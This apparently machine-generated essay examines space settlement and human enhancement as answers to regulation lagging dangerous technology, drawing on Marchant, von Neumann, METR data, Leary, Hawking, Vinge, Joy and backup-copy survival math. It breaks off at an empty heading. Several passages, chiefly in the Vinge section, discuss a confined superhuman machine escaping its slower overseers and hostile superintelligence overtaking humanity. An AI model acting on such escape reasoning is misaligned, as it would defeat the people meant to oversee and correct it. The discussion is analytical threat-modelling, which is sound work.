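# Leaving Earth or enhancing the mind as responses to technology that outpaces regulation

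## What problem are leaving Earth and enhancing the mind meant to solve?

Leaving Earth and enhancing the human mind are two proposed responses to dangerous technology that develops faster than governments can regulate it. Legal scholars call this gap between a technology and the laws and institutions that govern it the pacing problem. Under the first proposal, some people would live in a settlement far enough from Earth, and independent enough of it, to survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth. Under the second, people would become more intelligent, by biological means or by coupling their minds to machines, and would then devise protections that nobody can devise today.

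Most gaps between technology and regulation are a nuisance, and some are costly, but the two proposals concern the rare gap that could cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, so a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if it killed few people. Discussions of how this might happen often involve two hypothetical technologies. Superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Molecular nanotechnology, an idea from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, would use machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. A related term, the technological singularity, means the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the term, held that human forecasts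 fail at that point and that laws could not prevent the singularity.

### Why law falls behind

Before a rule protects anyone, researchers must find evidence of harm, officials must draft the rule to fit the technology, parties with opposed interests must agree to it, and an agency must find the staff and technical standards to enforce it. Each step can take years. The technology keeps changing in the meantime, so the finished rule may fit a version that nobody uses any more.

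In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant (2011) attributes the delay to two faults, one of which is that legislators write statutes as if the facts won't change. In 1990 the US Congress set increasingly strict requirements for states that missed the federal limit on ozone. It tied them to the limit then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and long litigation followed.

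The other fault is that the institutions themselves are slowing down. Legislatures rarely take up a given subject, often do so after a disaster, and may not return to it for decades. Agencies have to compile more and more analysis for their rules to survive in court, and the courts follow precedent. Marchant's starkest example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or test animals. Congress believed that carcinogens were rare, but scientists soon came to think that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but judges repeatedly refused to let them, and Congress didn't change the law until 1996.

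Marchant thinks slower law is sometimes better. It gives people stability, and in 2011 he thought it was too early to regulate nanotechnology because nobody could yet say what its risks were or even define the field properly. More efficient committees may therefore not be enough to solve the pacing problem, since some of the delay comes from ignorance about the technology.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, had described this point as a dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, regulators could still change its course, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, he wrote in his book, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then companies have invested in the technology, customers have arranged their lives around it, and both will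 resist changes to it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines some forty years of experience and finds the dilemma real but often manageable. Industrial democracies did clean up their cars, though they began only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. New technologies often do damage through old mechanisms, such as combustion gases, which regulators already understand. The mechanisms are harder to analyse in civil aviation and nuclear power, but engineers added several layers of redundant protection, and monitoring was practical because a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems. The article's hard cases include risks with newly identified causes, risks that depend on how people and governments react to an invention, and capabilities too diffuse to define. AI seems to belong to at least the last group.

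According to that article, regulation that lags and then catches up is a success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Existential catastrophes are irreversible by definition, so they do not meet that condition. Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling report that he advised societies to keep several technical options open and to favour decisions that they could later correct, but this advice also fails if an error leaves nobody able to correct it.

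### Von Neumann on running out of room

Law also lagged behind industry in the nineteenth century, and the world survived. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) offered an explanation for why it did and why it might not again. He was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission and had contributed to the hydrogen bomb.

Von Neumann argued that people mostly used faster machines and communications to do larger things in the same time, over larger areas and in larger political units. They seldom did the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities. Room to spread absorbed the tensions that new technology caused, and von Neumann called this room a safety factor. The size of the planet limits it, and he thought the limit was close by 1955, writing that "we are running out of room."

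The effect appeared first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to function as military units, and nuclear weapons then made every country too small. Von Neumann feared that even minor inventions in nuclear weapons could now decide a conflict before anyone had time to devise a specific countermeasure. The loss of room thus becomes a loss of time, which connects his argument to the pacing problem. He expected peaceful technologies to have similar effects. If people learned to control the climate, for example, measures in the Arctic might alter the weather of temperate countries that had never agreed to them.

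Von Neumann dismissed prohibition as a "pseudosolution". He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any attempt to separate them would break down within about a decade. A ban would also have to hold worldwide, and any authority able to enforce it would be a sign that humanity had already solved its international problems. He also thought that industrial civilisation would not accept such restraint unless the disasters had already happened. He saw no alternative to a long series of small, correct decisions, which he said would require patience, flexibility and intelligence.

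He proposed neither leaving Earth nor enhancing the mind, and each only partly fits the problem he described. A settlement in space would reopen the frontier whose closing he described, but the expansion he had in mind relieved tensions among people who went on living together in one economy, rather than letting a few outlive the rest. Enhancement would supply more intelligence, one of the three qualities on his list, but by intelligence he meant day-to-day judgment, which a drug or an implant may not improve. His timetable also calls for some caution, since he expected deliberate intervention in the climate within a few decades, on a scale hard to imagine, and seventy years later nothing of the kind has happened.

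### How wide the gap is now

Artificial intelligence gives the clearest current comparison of the two speeds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long a human expert takes to do them. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks. By those estimates, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time was about seven months.

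METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a newer and slightly longer doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. It also reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

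The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. The Act had already been agreed, but officially the delay was needed because technical standards came late and member states were slow to set up their national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' note of 20 November, still gives the postponed dates and advises companies not to count on a further extension.

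If the 3.6-month doubling continues, a horizon of one working week in November 2026 would grow to about eleven weeks when the first high-risk duties begin, and to about a working year when the second set does. At the older seven-month rate, it would grow to three and a half weeks and then seven and a half weeks.

Both sides of this comparison are more complicated than the arithmetic. Much of the AI Act already applies. Its prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and its duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026. However, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gave itself more time and did not repair the faults she sees in the Act.

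METR's curve describes tasks whose success a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) points to OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

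There is also evidence that AI development is accelerating. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to using AI in the work itself, though this estimate is very uncertain. Outsiders cannot check the finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

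So the true rate for work that matters is in dispute, and a task horizon doesn't measure danger in any case. But the pacing problem exists even without the fastest estimate. Europe will have taken more than six years to get from a proposal to its first high-risk duties. Even if the task horizon doubles only every seven months, it would double about eleven times in six and a half years.

### The responses, and the two arguments

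Governments could slow the technology by banning it or limiting how fast developers may proceed. They could also speed up their own institutions, for instance with the specialised courts that Marchant discusses, or with statutes that expire unless legislators renew them, which he also discusses. Engineers could build defences, such as vaccines against an engineered virus. Some people could leave Earth. People could also enhance their own minds in the hope of responding better.

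Leaving Earth and enhancing the mind appeal to people who doubt that governments will slow technology down or regulate it faster. Both also have an advantage over regulation. A regulator has to know what the danger is, and Collingridge argued that this knowledge comes late. A distant settlement or a more capable mind might help against a danger that nobody has identified yet, so work on either could begin before there is evidence of the danger.

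The argument for leaving Earth runs as follows.

- A1. Some technology could cause an existential catastrophe on Earth.
- A2. Laws and institutions will not adapt in time to prevent it.
- A3. The catastrophe would not reach a settlement far from Earth.
- A4. Before it happens, people can found a self-sufficient settlement, meaning one that could survive and reproduce indefinitely with no supplies from Earth.
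- A5. Founding the settlement would not create new dangers as large as the ones it guards against.
- Therefore, founding such a settlement is a way for humanity to survive where regulation fails.

The argument for enhancement starts from the same two claims.

- B1. Some technology could cause an existential catastrophe.
- B2. Laws and institutions, with people as they now are, will not adapt in time to prevent it.
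- B3. More intelligent people would find and carry out responses that present-day people cannot.
- B4. Before the catastrophe happens, enhancement can raise ability by enough, and in enough people, to make that difference.
- B5. Enhanced people would improve protection by more than they would speed up the dangerous technology.
- Therefore, enhancing people is a way to prevent a catastrophe that regulation would otherwise miss.

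If the first argument succeeds, humanity survives, but nearly everyone alive at the time may still die. If the second succeeds, everyone is protected, but it depends heavily on B3, which is more plausible for some causes of legal delay than for others. Cleverer people might well spot a harm sooner and draft a better rule. It is less clear that they would agree sooner, since states and companies would still have opposed interests, and cleverer advocates to press them.

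A4 and B4 both contain a deadline, and the same deadline applies to every other response. Call the years from now until the danger arrives *T*. Call the lead time *L*, the years between starting work on a response and the day it gives real protection, and let *s* be the years that pass before anyone starts. The response helps only if

*s* + *L* < *T*.

Von Neumann was asking about this inequality when he wondered whether people could make the required adjustments fast enough. Nobody knows *T*, so one has to estimate the chance that protection arrives first, and a response with a long lead time may still be worth starting if the danger might be far off. *T* can also change. Slowing a technology makes *T* larger, which gives every other response a better chance. Enhancement could make *T* smaller if more intelligent researchers began by finishing the dangerous technology early.

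## What did early writers on the singularity say about the two escapes?

### Leary and Hawking propose both

Timothy Leary paired the two proposals in the 1970s, though he wasn't trying to escape from superintelligence or self-copying machines. He was a psychologist who had left Harvard in 1963 and become famous for promoting LSD. He called his later programme SMI²LE, for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. The Outline, an online magazine, traces the acronym to his book *Terra II* (1974). After leaving jail in 1976, he borrowed ideas from Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who championed settlements in orbit. The historian Patrick McCray writes in *Timothy Leary SMI²LEs at Carl Sagan* (2013) that O'Neill kept his distance and mostly ignored him.

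In *Space Migration*, the typescript of a talk he gave after the 1976 election, Leary described orbiting cylinders up to thirty miles long, which settlers would build from lunar soil. His main complaint about Earth was crowding. He thought fuel, water and living space were running short and centralised states were squeezing out small communities. In orbit, groups that couldn't get along would each build their own world. He said intelligent people had always moved on rather than fight over territory, because whoever wins it has to keep defending it. Von Neumann had made a similar point about room to spread twenty years earlier.

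Leary also told his audience that there was "no hope in politics". Leary, Wilson and Koopman (1977) describe elected representation in *Neuropolitics* as a relic of the horse-drawn culture that produced the American Constitution. This is close to the pacing problem, but their remedy was for citizens to register their opinions immediately over electronic networks, which would not require leaving Earth or enhancing the mind.

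Leary thought migration and intelligence depended on each other. Without more intelligence, migrants would take their boredom with them, and new surroundings would make them smarter. By intelligence he meant new "circuits" in the nervous system, such as those for consciously controlling one's heartbeat, and he dismissed IQ as an academic invention. As evidence he cited about 25 astronauts and cosmonauts who had walked in space or on the Moon. More than half, he said, came back transformed, and one of them, Edgar Mitchell, had quit his job and founded an institute to study consciousness. But a new interest does not show that someone has gained a new ability, and Leary did not compare the group with people who had stayed on the ground.

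Survival heads Leary's list of 24 reasons for leaving, but he presented leaving as evolution pushing a species out of its nest. In his introduction to *Neuropolitics*, Daniel Gilbertson even wrote that the prophets of nuclear doom are wrong, and that *Homo sapiens* will give way to a new human species better suited to new worlds. Leary predicted that within a decade or two, more than half his audience would live in orbit, work there or at least visit. He also cited O'Neill's projections that by 2020 more people would be leaving Earth than being born on it. Neither happened, so he underestimated the lead time *L* in the inequality above by at least decades.

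Leary was inconsistent about who would go. In the talk he invited everyone, and *Neuropolitics* ends with a plan for cooperatives that would pool their members' money to build settlements. But the books he wrote in prison rank people genetically and place most of humanity below him, according to Philosophy for Life's *Timothy Leary's psychedelic eugenics*. In *Exo-Psychology* (1982), Leary dismissed people who wanted to spend the resources on relieving suffering on Earth, calling their objections "larval protests". He did worry about distribution when he discussed life extension, saying that soldiers, politicians and the rich would compete for the longevity pill on a crowded planet. He did not extend this worry to drugs or implants that raise intelligence, though it applies to them too.

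The physicist Stephen Hawking recommended both escapes in 2001, with dangerous technology in mind. The German magazine *Focus* had asked him whether intelligent robots or genetically engineered people were more likely to succeed humanity. Newspapers then reported that he wanted to alter human DNA to keep ahead of computers, so the website KurzweilAI.net asked him for his original words, which appear in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001). He had said that genetic engineering would work, but slowly, because a change to the genetic code takes about 18 years to show its effect, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. At those rates, twelve doublings would make computers about 4,000 times as fast before the first altered children grew up. Hawking concluded that people urgently needed direct connections between brains and computers, so that computers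 would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who runs the website, broadly agreed. In his *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), he accepted that machine intelligence was accelerating and thought that enhancement through childbirth would be absurdly slow. Hawking's comparison is a good argument against relying on the genetic route alone, but a weaker one for brain connections, because he gave no estimate of how long those would take. Also, a computer that runs 4,000 times as fast does not become 4,000 times as intelligent.

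His remarks on space came out a month later in a *Daily Telegraph* article, *Colonies in space may be only hope, says Hawking* (Highfield, 2001). The danger this time was an engineered virus. *Humans are done for, says Hawking* (Mail & Guardian, 2001) reports that he worried more about biology in the long term than about nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons need large facilities and genetic engineering needs only a small laboratory. A news report on Hayadan, an Israeli science site, adds that nobody could monitor every such laboratory. This is a different reason for doubting regulation from Marchant's. Even a good law passed in time would fail if inspectors couldn't find the people breaking it.

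Hawking doubted that humanity would survive another thousand years unless it spread into space, according to a Reuters report that Molloy (2001) reposted as *Humans doomed without space colonies, says Hawking*. An expert on doomsday scenarios told Space.com that the prediction was "fatalistic and highly unlikely", in an article Molloy (2001) also shared. A day after the space article, the *Telegraph* ran a question-and-answer piece by Highfield (2001) in which Hawking repeated his remarks about computers and the brain. So he proposed settlements as the response to the virus and brain connections as the response to the computers, and he treated only the brain connections as urgent. A thousand years would leave time for a response that takes very long to prepare, though a virus could escape much sooner.

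### Vinge's doubts about both

In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) gave a reason for expecting governments to fail even if they acted quickly. Even if every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it", each advance in automation would still offer a military, economic or even artistic advantage, so forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first. On this view, faster courts and expiring statutes would not help, because the obstacle is rivalry. Vinge asserts this more than he argues for it. Rival states have sometimes agreed to limit weapons that they all wanted. Whether they can do so depends partly on how well they can verify each other's compliance, which the paper doesn't discuss.

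Vinge was no more hopeful about controlling a superhuman machine once it existed. Drexler agreed that such machines were coming soon, but argued that people could confine them and safely examine what they produced. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being locked at home, with limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. A week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He also rejected building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

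Vinge wrote that people might still be able to choose a better starting point for the singularity, since even the largest avalanche starts with something small. One option was what he called intelligence amplification, which ranged from computer networks and human-machine chess teams to electrodes in the brain. He thought this would be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in human beings. He also noticed that much of this work was already under way without being described as enhancement, since every improvement in people's access to information in a sense increased their intelligence.

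Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer, partly because people would be taking part in the change themselves. By the end of the discussion he would no longer vouch for its safety. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that millions of years of evolution have made humans see competition as deadly, even in a modern world where losers can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. He thought a mind designed from scratch might be more benign. He still wanted people to consider amplification, since it might give them more options.

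Enhancing everybody might address the worry about a small elite, but not the worry about how human beings see rivals, because it would produce many powerful people who see each other that way. This second worry counts directly against the claim that enhanced people would improve protection more than they would speed up the danger (B5). His remarks about designed minds are less convincing, because he offers no evidence that they would be gentler, and a few paragraphs earlier he had predicted that competition would favour the dangerous ones.

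Vinge makes only one remark about leaving Earth in the paper. Science-fiction writers, he wrote, had come to feel that they couldn't see past the singularity. They might once have thought of galactic empires as a posthuman domain, but "Now, sadly, even interplanetary ones are." He did not develop this into an argument, but it bears on timing. If superhuman intelligence comes before people can live across the solar system, there will be no settlement when they need it, and premise A4 fails. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, which would have left at most 37 years to build a settlement.

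Vinge also considered the best case for enhancement, in which people would become their own successors. Those who declined to change would be treated kindly and might even appear to be in charge. But a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to grow or start repeating itself, and he wondered what fellow feeling it could have with the person it had once been. So enhancement might not protect everyone. The unenhanced would depend on the goodwill of the enhanced, who might eventually have little in common with the people who had wanted protection.

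### Reaching the singularity first

Some of Vinge's readers drew the opposite lesson and proposed to hurry the singularity along. In 1997 Dan Clemmensen argued on an internet mailing list that people must try to bring it on before anyone learned to design "evil goo", a hostile form of self-copying machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted this and called it interesting, but he objected that Clemmensen had followed Vinge in defining the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless (Bostrom (1997)). Bostrom preferred to call that point a horizon and to keep "singularity" for the explosive change itself. He worried that Vinge's definition encouraged people to stop thinking.

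If the definition means that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, then nobody can say that world will be safer than one with evil goo in it. Anyone who wants to hurry toward the singularity therefore has to claim some knowledge of what comes after it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence from the same circle, turned the idea into a programme in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999–2000). He argued that AI had to be developed before nanotechnology. He also thought that AI would be easier to achieve than human enhancement, the reverse of what Vinge had written in 1993. On his view, then, enhancing humans would be too slow to provide an escape, for much the same reason that Hawking later gave against genetic engineering, and the greater intelligence that rescues people would belong to a machine.

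The economist Robin Hanson wanted the idea of the singularity examined more carefully, so he invited 34 people to comment on it, and 13 did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). One of them was Bostrom, whose comment was later reprinted in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*. He thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology would each soon lead to the other. If so, racing to reach superintelligence first seems less like a way to avoid nanotechnology, since a superintelligence would quickly develop it. The race might still determine who, or what, controls nanotechnology when it arrives.

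Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation that would spread in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He offered this as an example of something people could predict, against Vinge's claim that the posthuman world was unknowable, and he wasn't discussing refuges. But if he was right, distance would give settlers little protection, because they would travel more slowly than the wave and it would overtake them. Premise A3, that the catastrophe would not reach a settlement far from Earth, would then be false for this danger, though it could still be true for Hawking's virus.

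Two other participants commented on what more intelligence would do. The novelist David Brin feared that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups and eventually to individuals, and he thought humanity needed a rapid growth in "sanity and wisdom" in response. He looked for it in education and in open information that lets people hold one another to account, neither of which requires implants. Hanson doubted that gains in intelligence lead to further gains as quickly as Vinge supposed. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but steadily, and computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up the improvement of computer chips, because the design problems had also grown harder. If the same is true of enhancement in general, it is less likely to set off runaway growth in intelligence, but also less likely to rescue anyone at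 short notice.

In his replies, Vinge said that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. He feared an arms race between two states with military programmes to create superhuman intellects, both convinced that whoever succeeded first would win a final victory. As each spied on the other, the race would come down to the last few hours, when both would take enormous risks, and he thought this might cause extinction. A secret programme to amplify the intelligence of a few officers or scientists would fit this description as well as an AI programme would.

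The debate continued on a mailing list, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve some of it. There Vinge ranked the possible futures by likelihood, though he called the exercise foolish. He put a very rapid transition through vast numbers of small networked devices first, no singularity second, and amplification in a tie for third. He agreed that amplification might be slow to develop, but thought it could become explosive once it happened, or could emerge from research that hadn't seemed relevant. Governments would find it hard to regulate enhancement that emerged this way, since nobody would know which research to watch.

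### Joy's case for giving the technology up

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, rejected both hurrying and fleeing. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* in April 2000, he warned that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, and that people could misuse these technologies without the large facilities and rare materials that nuclear weapons require.

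Joy objected to the suggestion that humanity should move beyond Earth as soon as possible for two reasons. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, nearly all of humanity, if the species could survive only by leaving quickly. He also suggested that the settlers would probably take the problems with them, or find later that the problems had followed. The first objection concerns fairness, and it would stand even if a settlement worked perfectly. The second disputes A3. Bostrom's colonising superintelligence shows one way a danger might follow the settlers, but Joy's point is broader, because settlers who carry the same knowledge can also make the same mistakes.

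Joy also rejected defensive technology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler had proposed active shields against hostile replicators, like an immune system for the living world. Joy answered that such a shield could attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body, and that nobody could build shields against the other technologies in time. He thought the only realistic course was what he called relinquishment, in which people would stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

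Vinge had already argued in 1993 that whoever gives up a technology hands it to a rival, which is an objection to relinquishment. In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2005) said that there were very good arguments that banning forms of research is futile. Joy's own reason for fearing these technologies, that people could use them without large facilities, also makes an agreement to give them up hard to check. Hawking also started from the fact that small laboratories are enough, but he concluded that people should leave Earth.

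### Vinge's later hopes for amplification

By 2005 Vinge was making a more modest case for enhancement. He distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might last less than a hundred hours and come without obvious warning. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. He thought enhancement might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. He conceded that this might not slow the transition at all, but people might be able to think about what was happening and keep some control over it.

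This claim is weaker than B3, the claim that enhanced people would find responses that present-day people cannot. Here, enhanced people would only keep up with machines that would otherwise surpass them. But it is easier to believe, because it doesn't require anyone to solve the whole problem in advance.

Vinge's friend Mike Gannis repeated the objection that evolution has left human brains with "millions of years of bloody baggage", as Vinge paraphrased him, and that machines built from scratch might be less destructive. Gannis joked that the only person he would trust to become a god first was himself. Vinge accepted the objection about evolution and suggested two ways of reducing the danger. He argued that governments and others should strongly encourage public research on amplification, since nobody could ban secret military research on it. He also argued that as many people as possible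 should benefit from it, because he saw humanity as a whole as already a source of greater-than-human wisdom.

Both suggestions address the problem of a sinister elite better than the problem of evolved baggage. Open research makes it harder for one group to get far ahead of the rest, and a large number of enhanced people might restrain one another. But they would still have their evolved rivalry, and more ability to act on it. Military programmes can also use the results of public research, and Vinge had just said that nobody could stop those programmes.

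Vinge (2010) returned to the subject, observing that many enthusiasts found amplification comforting because, if you are getting smarter all the time, the singularity might seem no harder to navigate than earlier technological revolutions. He did not think extreme amplification would be especially safe if it came abruptly, but he allowed that it could come gradually. He also doubted that the biological part of an enhanced person could keep improving for long. He saw a similar limit in networks of people and computers, since there are only a few billion people, while the machines had much more room to grow.

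On Vinge's account, the advantage of enhancement is temporary. People and their near-term enhancements are already here, so they can keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. After that, he hoped, the machines would have their own reasons to keep human beings. Unlike Joy, he thought the future might need people, or something very like them, because living things depend on one another and machines may never overcome some of their deficiencies relative to biological life. Disasters can also happen to any kind of being, which would make ordinary humans "the all-purpose backup". That would give a superintelligence a reason to keep some people alive somewhere, but not to keep billions of them or let them run their own affairs.

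### Settling space if the singularity never comes

Vinge made his fullest case for leaving Earth in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but supposed for the sake of argument that it failed because nobody learned to write the software. In that case, large projects would collapse, demand for faster hardware would disappear, and nanotechnology would stall because it too depends on something like AI. He called this period the Age of Failed Dreams.

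He then sketched three ways in which history might continue. In the first, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War returns. He thought people had forgotten how narrowly the world avoided disaster between 1970 and 1990, when the superpowers might have fired tens of thousands of warheads within days. The second is a golden age, with a smaller and richer population. In the third, which he found much more plausible than the golden age, civilisation keeps falling and recovering for thousands of years. He said that almost nothing is known about such cycles, except that the worst of them could probably kill everyone on Earth. He therefore described self-sufficient settlements off Earth as humanity's best hope for long-term survival.

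Vinge warned anyone who came across the talk out of context that he was not proposing space settlement "as an alternative to, or evasion of, the Singularity". Settlements would probably matter in a world with superhuman intelligence too, but in ways nobody could now imagine. So he recommended leaving Earth mainly for futures in which the singularity never happens. The proposal also suits those futures better, because without superintelligence and nanotechnology, two of the dangers most likely to come soon are gone, and the settlers may have centuries to establish themselves.

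Vinge wanted people to settle space to learn as well as to survive. People don't know how dangerous a nuclear stand-off is or how quickly civilisation can recover from a collapse, and they have only one planet's history to learn from. In the Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of the talk, his main concern is that this history is a "perilously narrow" experiment. He compared the problem with judging a diet. One person's experience is weak evidence, so doctors rely on research such as the Framingham study, which has followed the health of a town in Massachusetts for decades. Over many centuries, thousands of human societies might form around different stars and exchange their histories by radio.

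This argument is unusual because it treats settlements as a way to improve regulation instead of replacing it. If one society had already tried a technology, others could learn from its experience early enough to escape Collingridge's dilemma. The societies would have to be independent enough to make different choices and survive long enough to report the results, so the scheme can't help with anything that happens this century. It also depends on a society's worst mistake not spreading to its neighbours.

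Vinge also answered some common objections. One was that the solar system has nowhere suitable to live and the stars are too far away. He replied that civilisations in the asteroid belt might have more potential wealth than those on Earth, and that even slow ships could reach the stars over tens of thousands of years. He conceded more to the objection that a serious space programme would be too dangerous in the short term, saying that cheap access to space is very close to having a weapon of mass destruction. He hoped that the risk would be small and that people would be much safer in the long run, but he didn't try to estimate either. He therefore granted that A5, in the argument for leaving, might be false for a while.

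Cost was the practical obstacle to leaving Earth. Vinge put the cost of launching a kilogram into low orbit at $5,000 to $10,000 since about 1980, and at that price he considered talk of people in space a "doubly gold-plated sham". Missions could carry very little, and their cargo had to be so compact and reliable that it became enormously expensive too. He urged people to reject any large human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to make launches at least ten times cheaper.

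To make launches cheap, he suggested prizes, turning NASA back towards basic research, and having governments or large companies promise to buy a fixed tonnage of launches every year at a set price. But he thought a military arms race might be the most likely route. He strongly disapproved of such a race because it could help bring back the nuclear stand-off, one of the dangers that made him want settlements.

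## Which technological dangers would distance from Earth protect against?

The argument for leaving Earth depends on assumption A3, that the catastrophe would not reach a distant settlement. This is much more plausible for a nuclear war than for a hostile superintelligence, and a simple calculation shows how much the difference matters.

### Settlements as insurance

If a disaster killed everyone on Earth, humanity would survive in a self-sufficient settlement on Mars unless something else killed the settlers too. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper by astronomers looking for alien civilisations, calls such a colony a "lifeboat" that could repopulate Earth after any disaster. It concludes that the threats to a species decrease as it spreads.

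Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out the mathematics behind this idea. If each of *N* copies of something has a chance *µ* of destruction in a given period, and their fates are independent, the chance of losing all of them in that period is *µ*ᴺ. With a one-in-ten chance per century, three settlements would all fail in the same century one time in a thousand. Any fixed number of settlements still dies out eventually, because even a tiny risk becomes almost certain to occur over enough periods. But Sandberg and Armstrong proved that the number needs to grow only as the logarithm of time, to a base smaller than 1/*µ*, to leave some chance of surviving forever. In the one-in-ten example, a base of 9 would mean about three settlements after a thousand centuries and about six after a million centuries.

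The proof assumes that survivors quickly replace any settlement they lose. It also assumes independent disasters, which the two researchers admit is very hard to arrange in practice. Some dangers could destroy every settlement, either at once or in turn. Call the chance of such a common-cause danger *c*, each settlement's separate chance of loss *q*, and the number of settlements *n*, counting Earth as one. Then

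P(all lost) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

Humanity is lost if the common-cause danger strikes, or if it doesn't and all *n* settlements fail separately. The following figures use *q* = 0.10 and are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values.

| Settlements, including Earth | Total risk if *c* = 0.10 | Total risk if *c* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.011 |
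| Limit as the number grows | 0.100 | 0.010 |

When *c* is 0.10, a second settlement cuts the total risk from 0.19 to 0.109, and a third barely lowers it further. When *c* is 0.01, a second settlement cuts the total risk from 0.109 to about 0.02. With the table's numbers, regulation that made the common-cause danger ten times less likely would therefore lower the total risk for people on one planet exactly as much as founding a second settlement and leaving that danger unchanged.

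The formula's assumptions favor settlements. It assumes that a young colony on Mars has the same chance of failing as Earth. If the colony's own chance were 0.5, the total risk in the first case would fall only to 0.145. The formula also treats *c* as fixed, although spreading out might increase it. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) argues that scattered societies would drift apart and might fight, and that this risk would outweigh the protection gained against astronomical disasters.

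In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts the insurance argument for risks that are statistically independent, but thinks many are not. Disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are somewhat more likely to occur on one planet if they occur on another. He considers two dangers almost completely correlated. One is artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that does not share human values. The other is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of space itself that would destroy everything it reached. Ord concludes that settling other planets would help by removing the uncorrelated risks, but could not make humanity secure.

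Partial correlation weakens the insurance without cancelling it. Sandberg and Armstrong give an example in which some copies share a single fate and the rest are independent. If two of four settlements were linked in this way, the four would protect humanity as well as three independent ones. War and disease therefore belong partly in *c* and partly in *q*, and how much distance helps depends on how each would spread between settlements.

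### War, disease and self-copying machines

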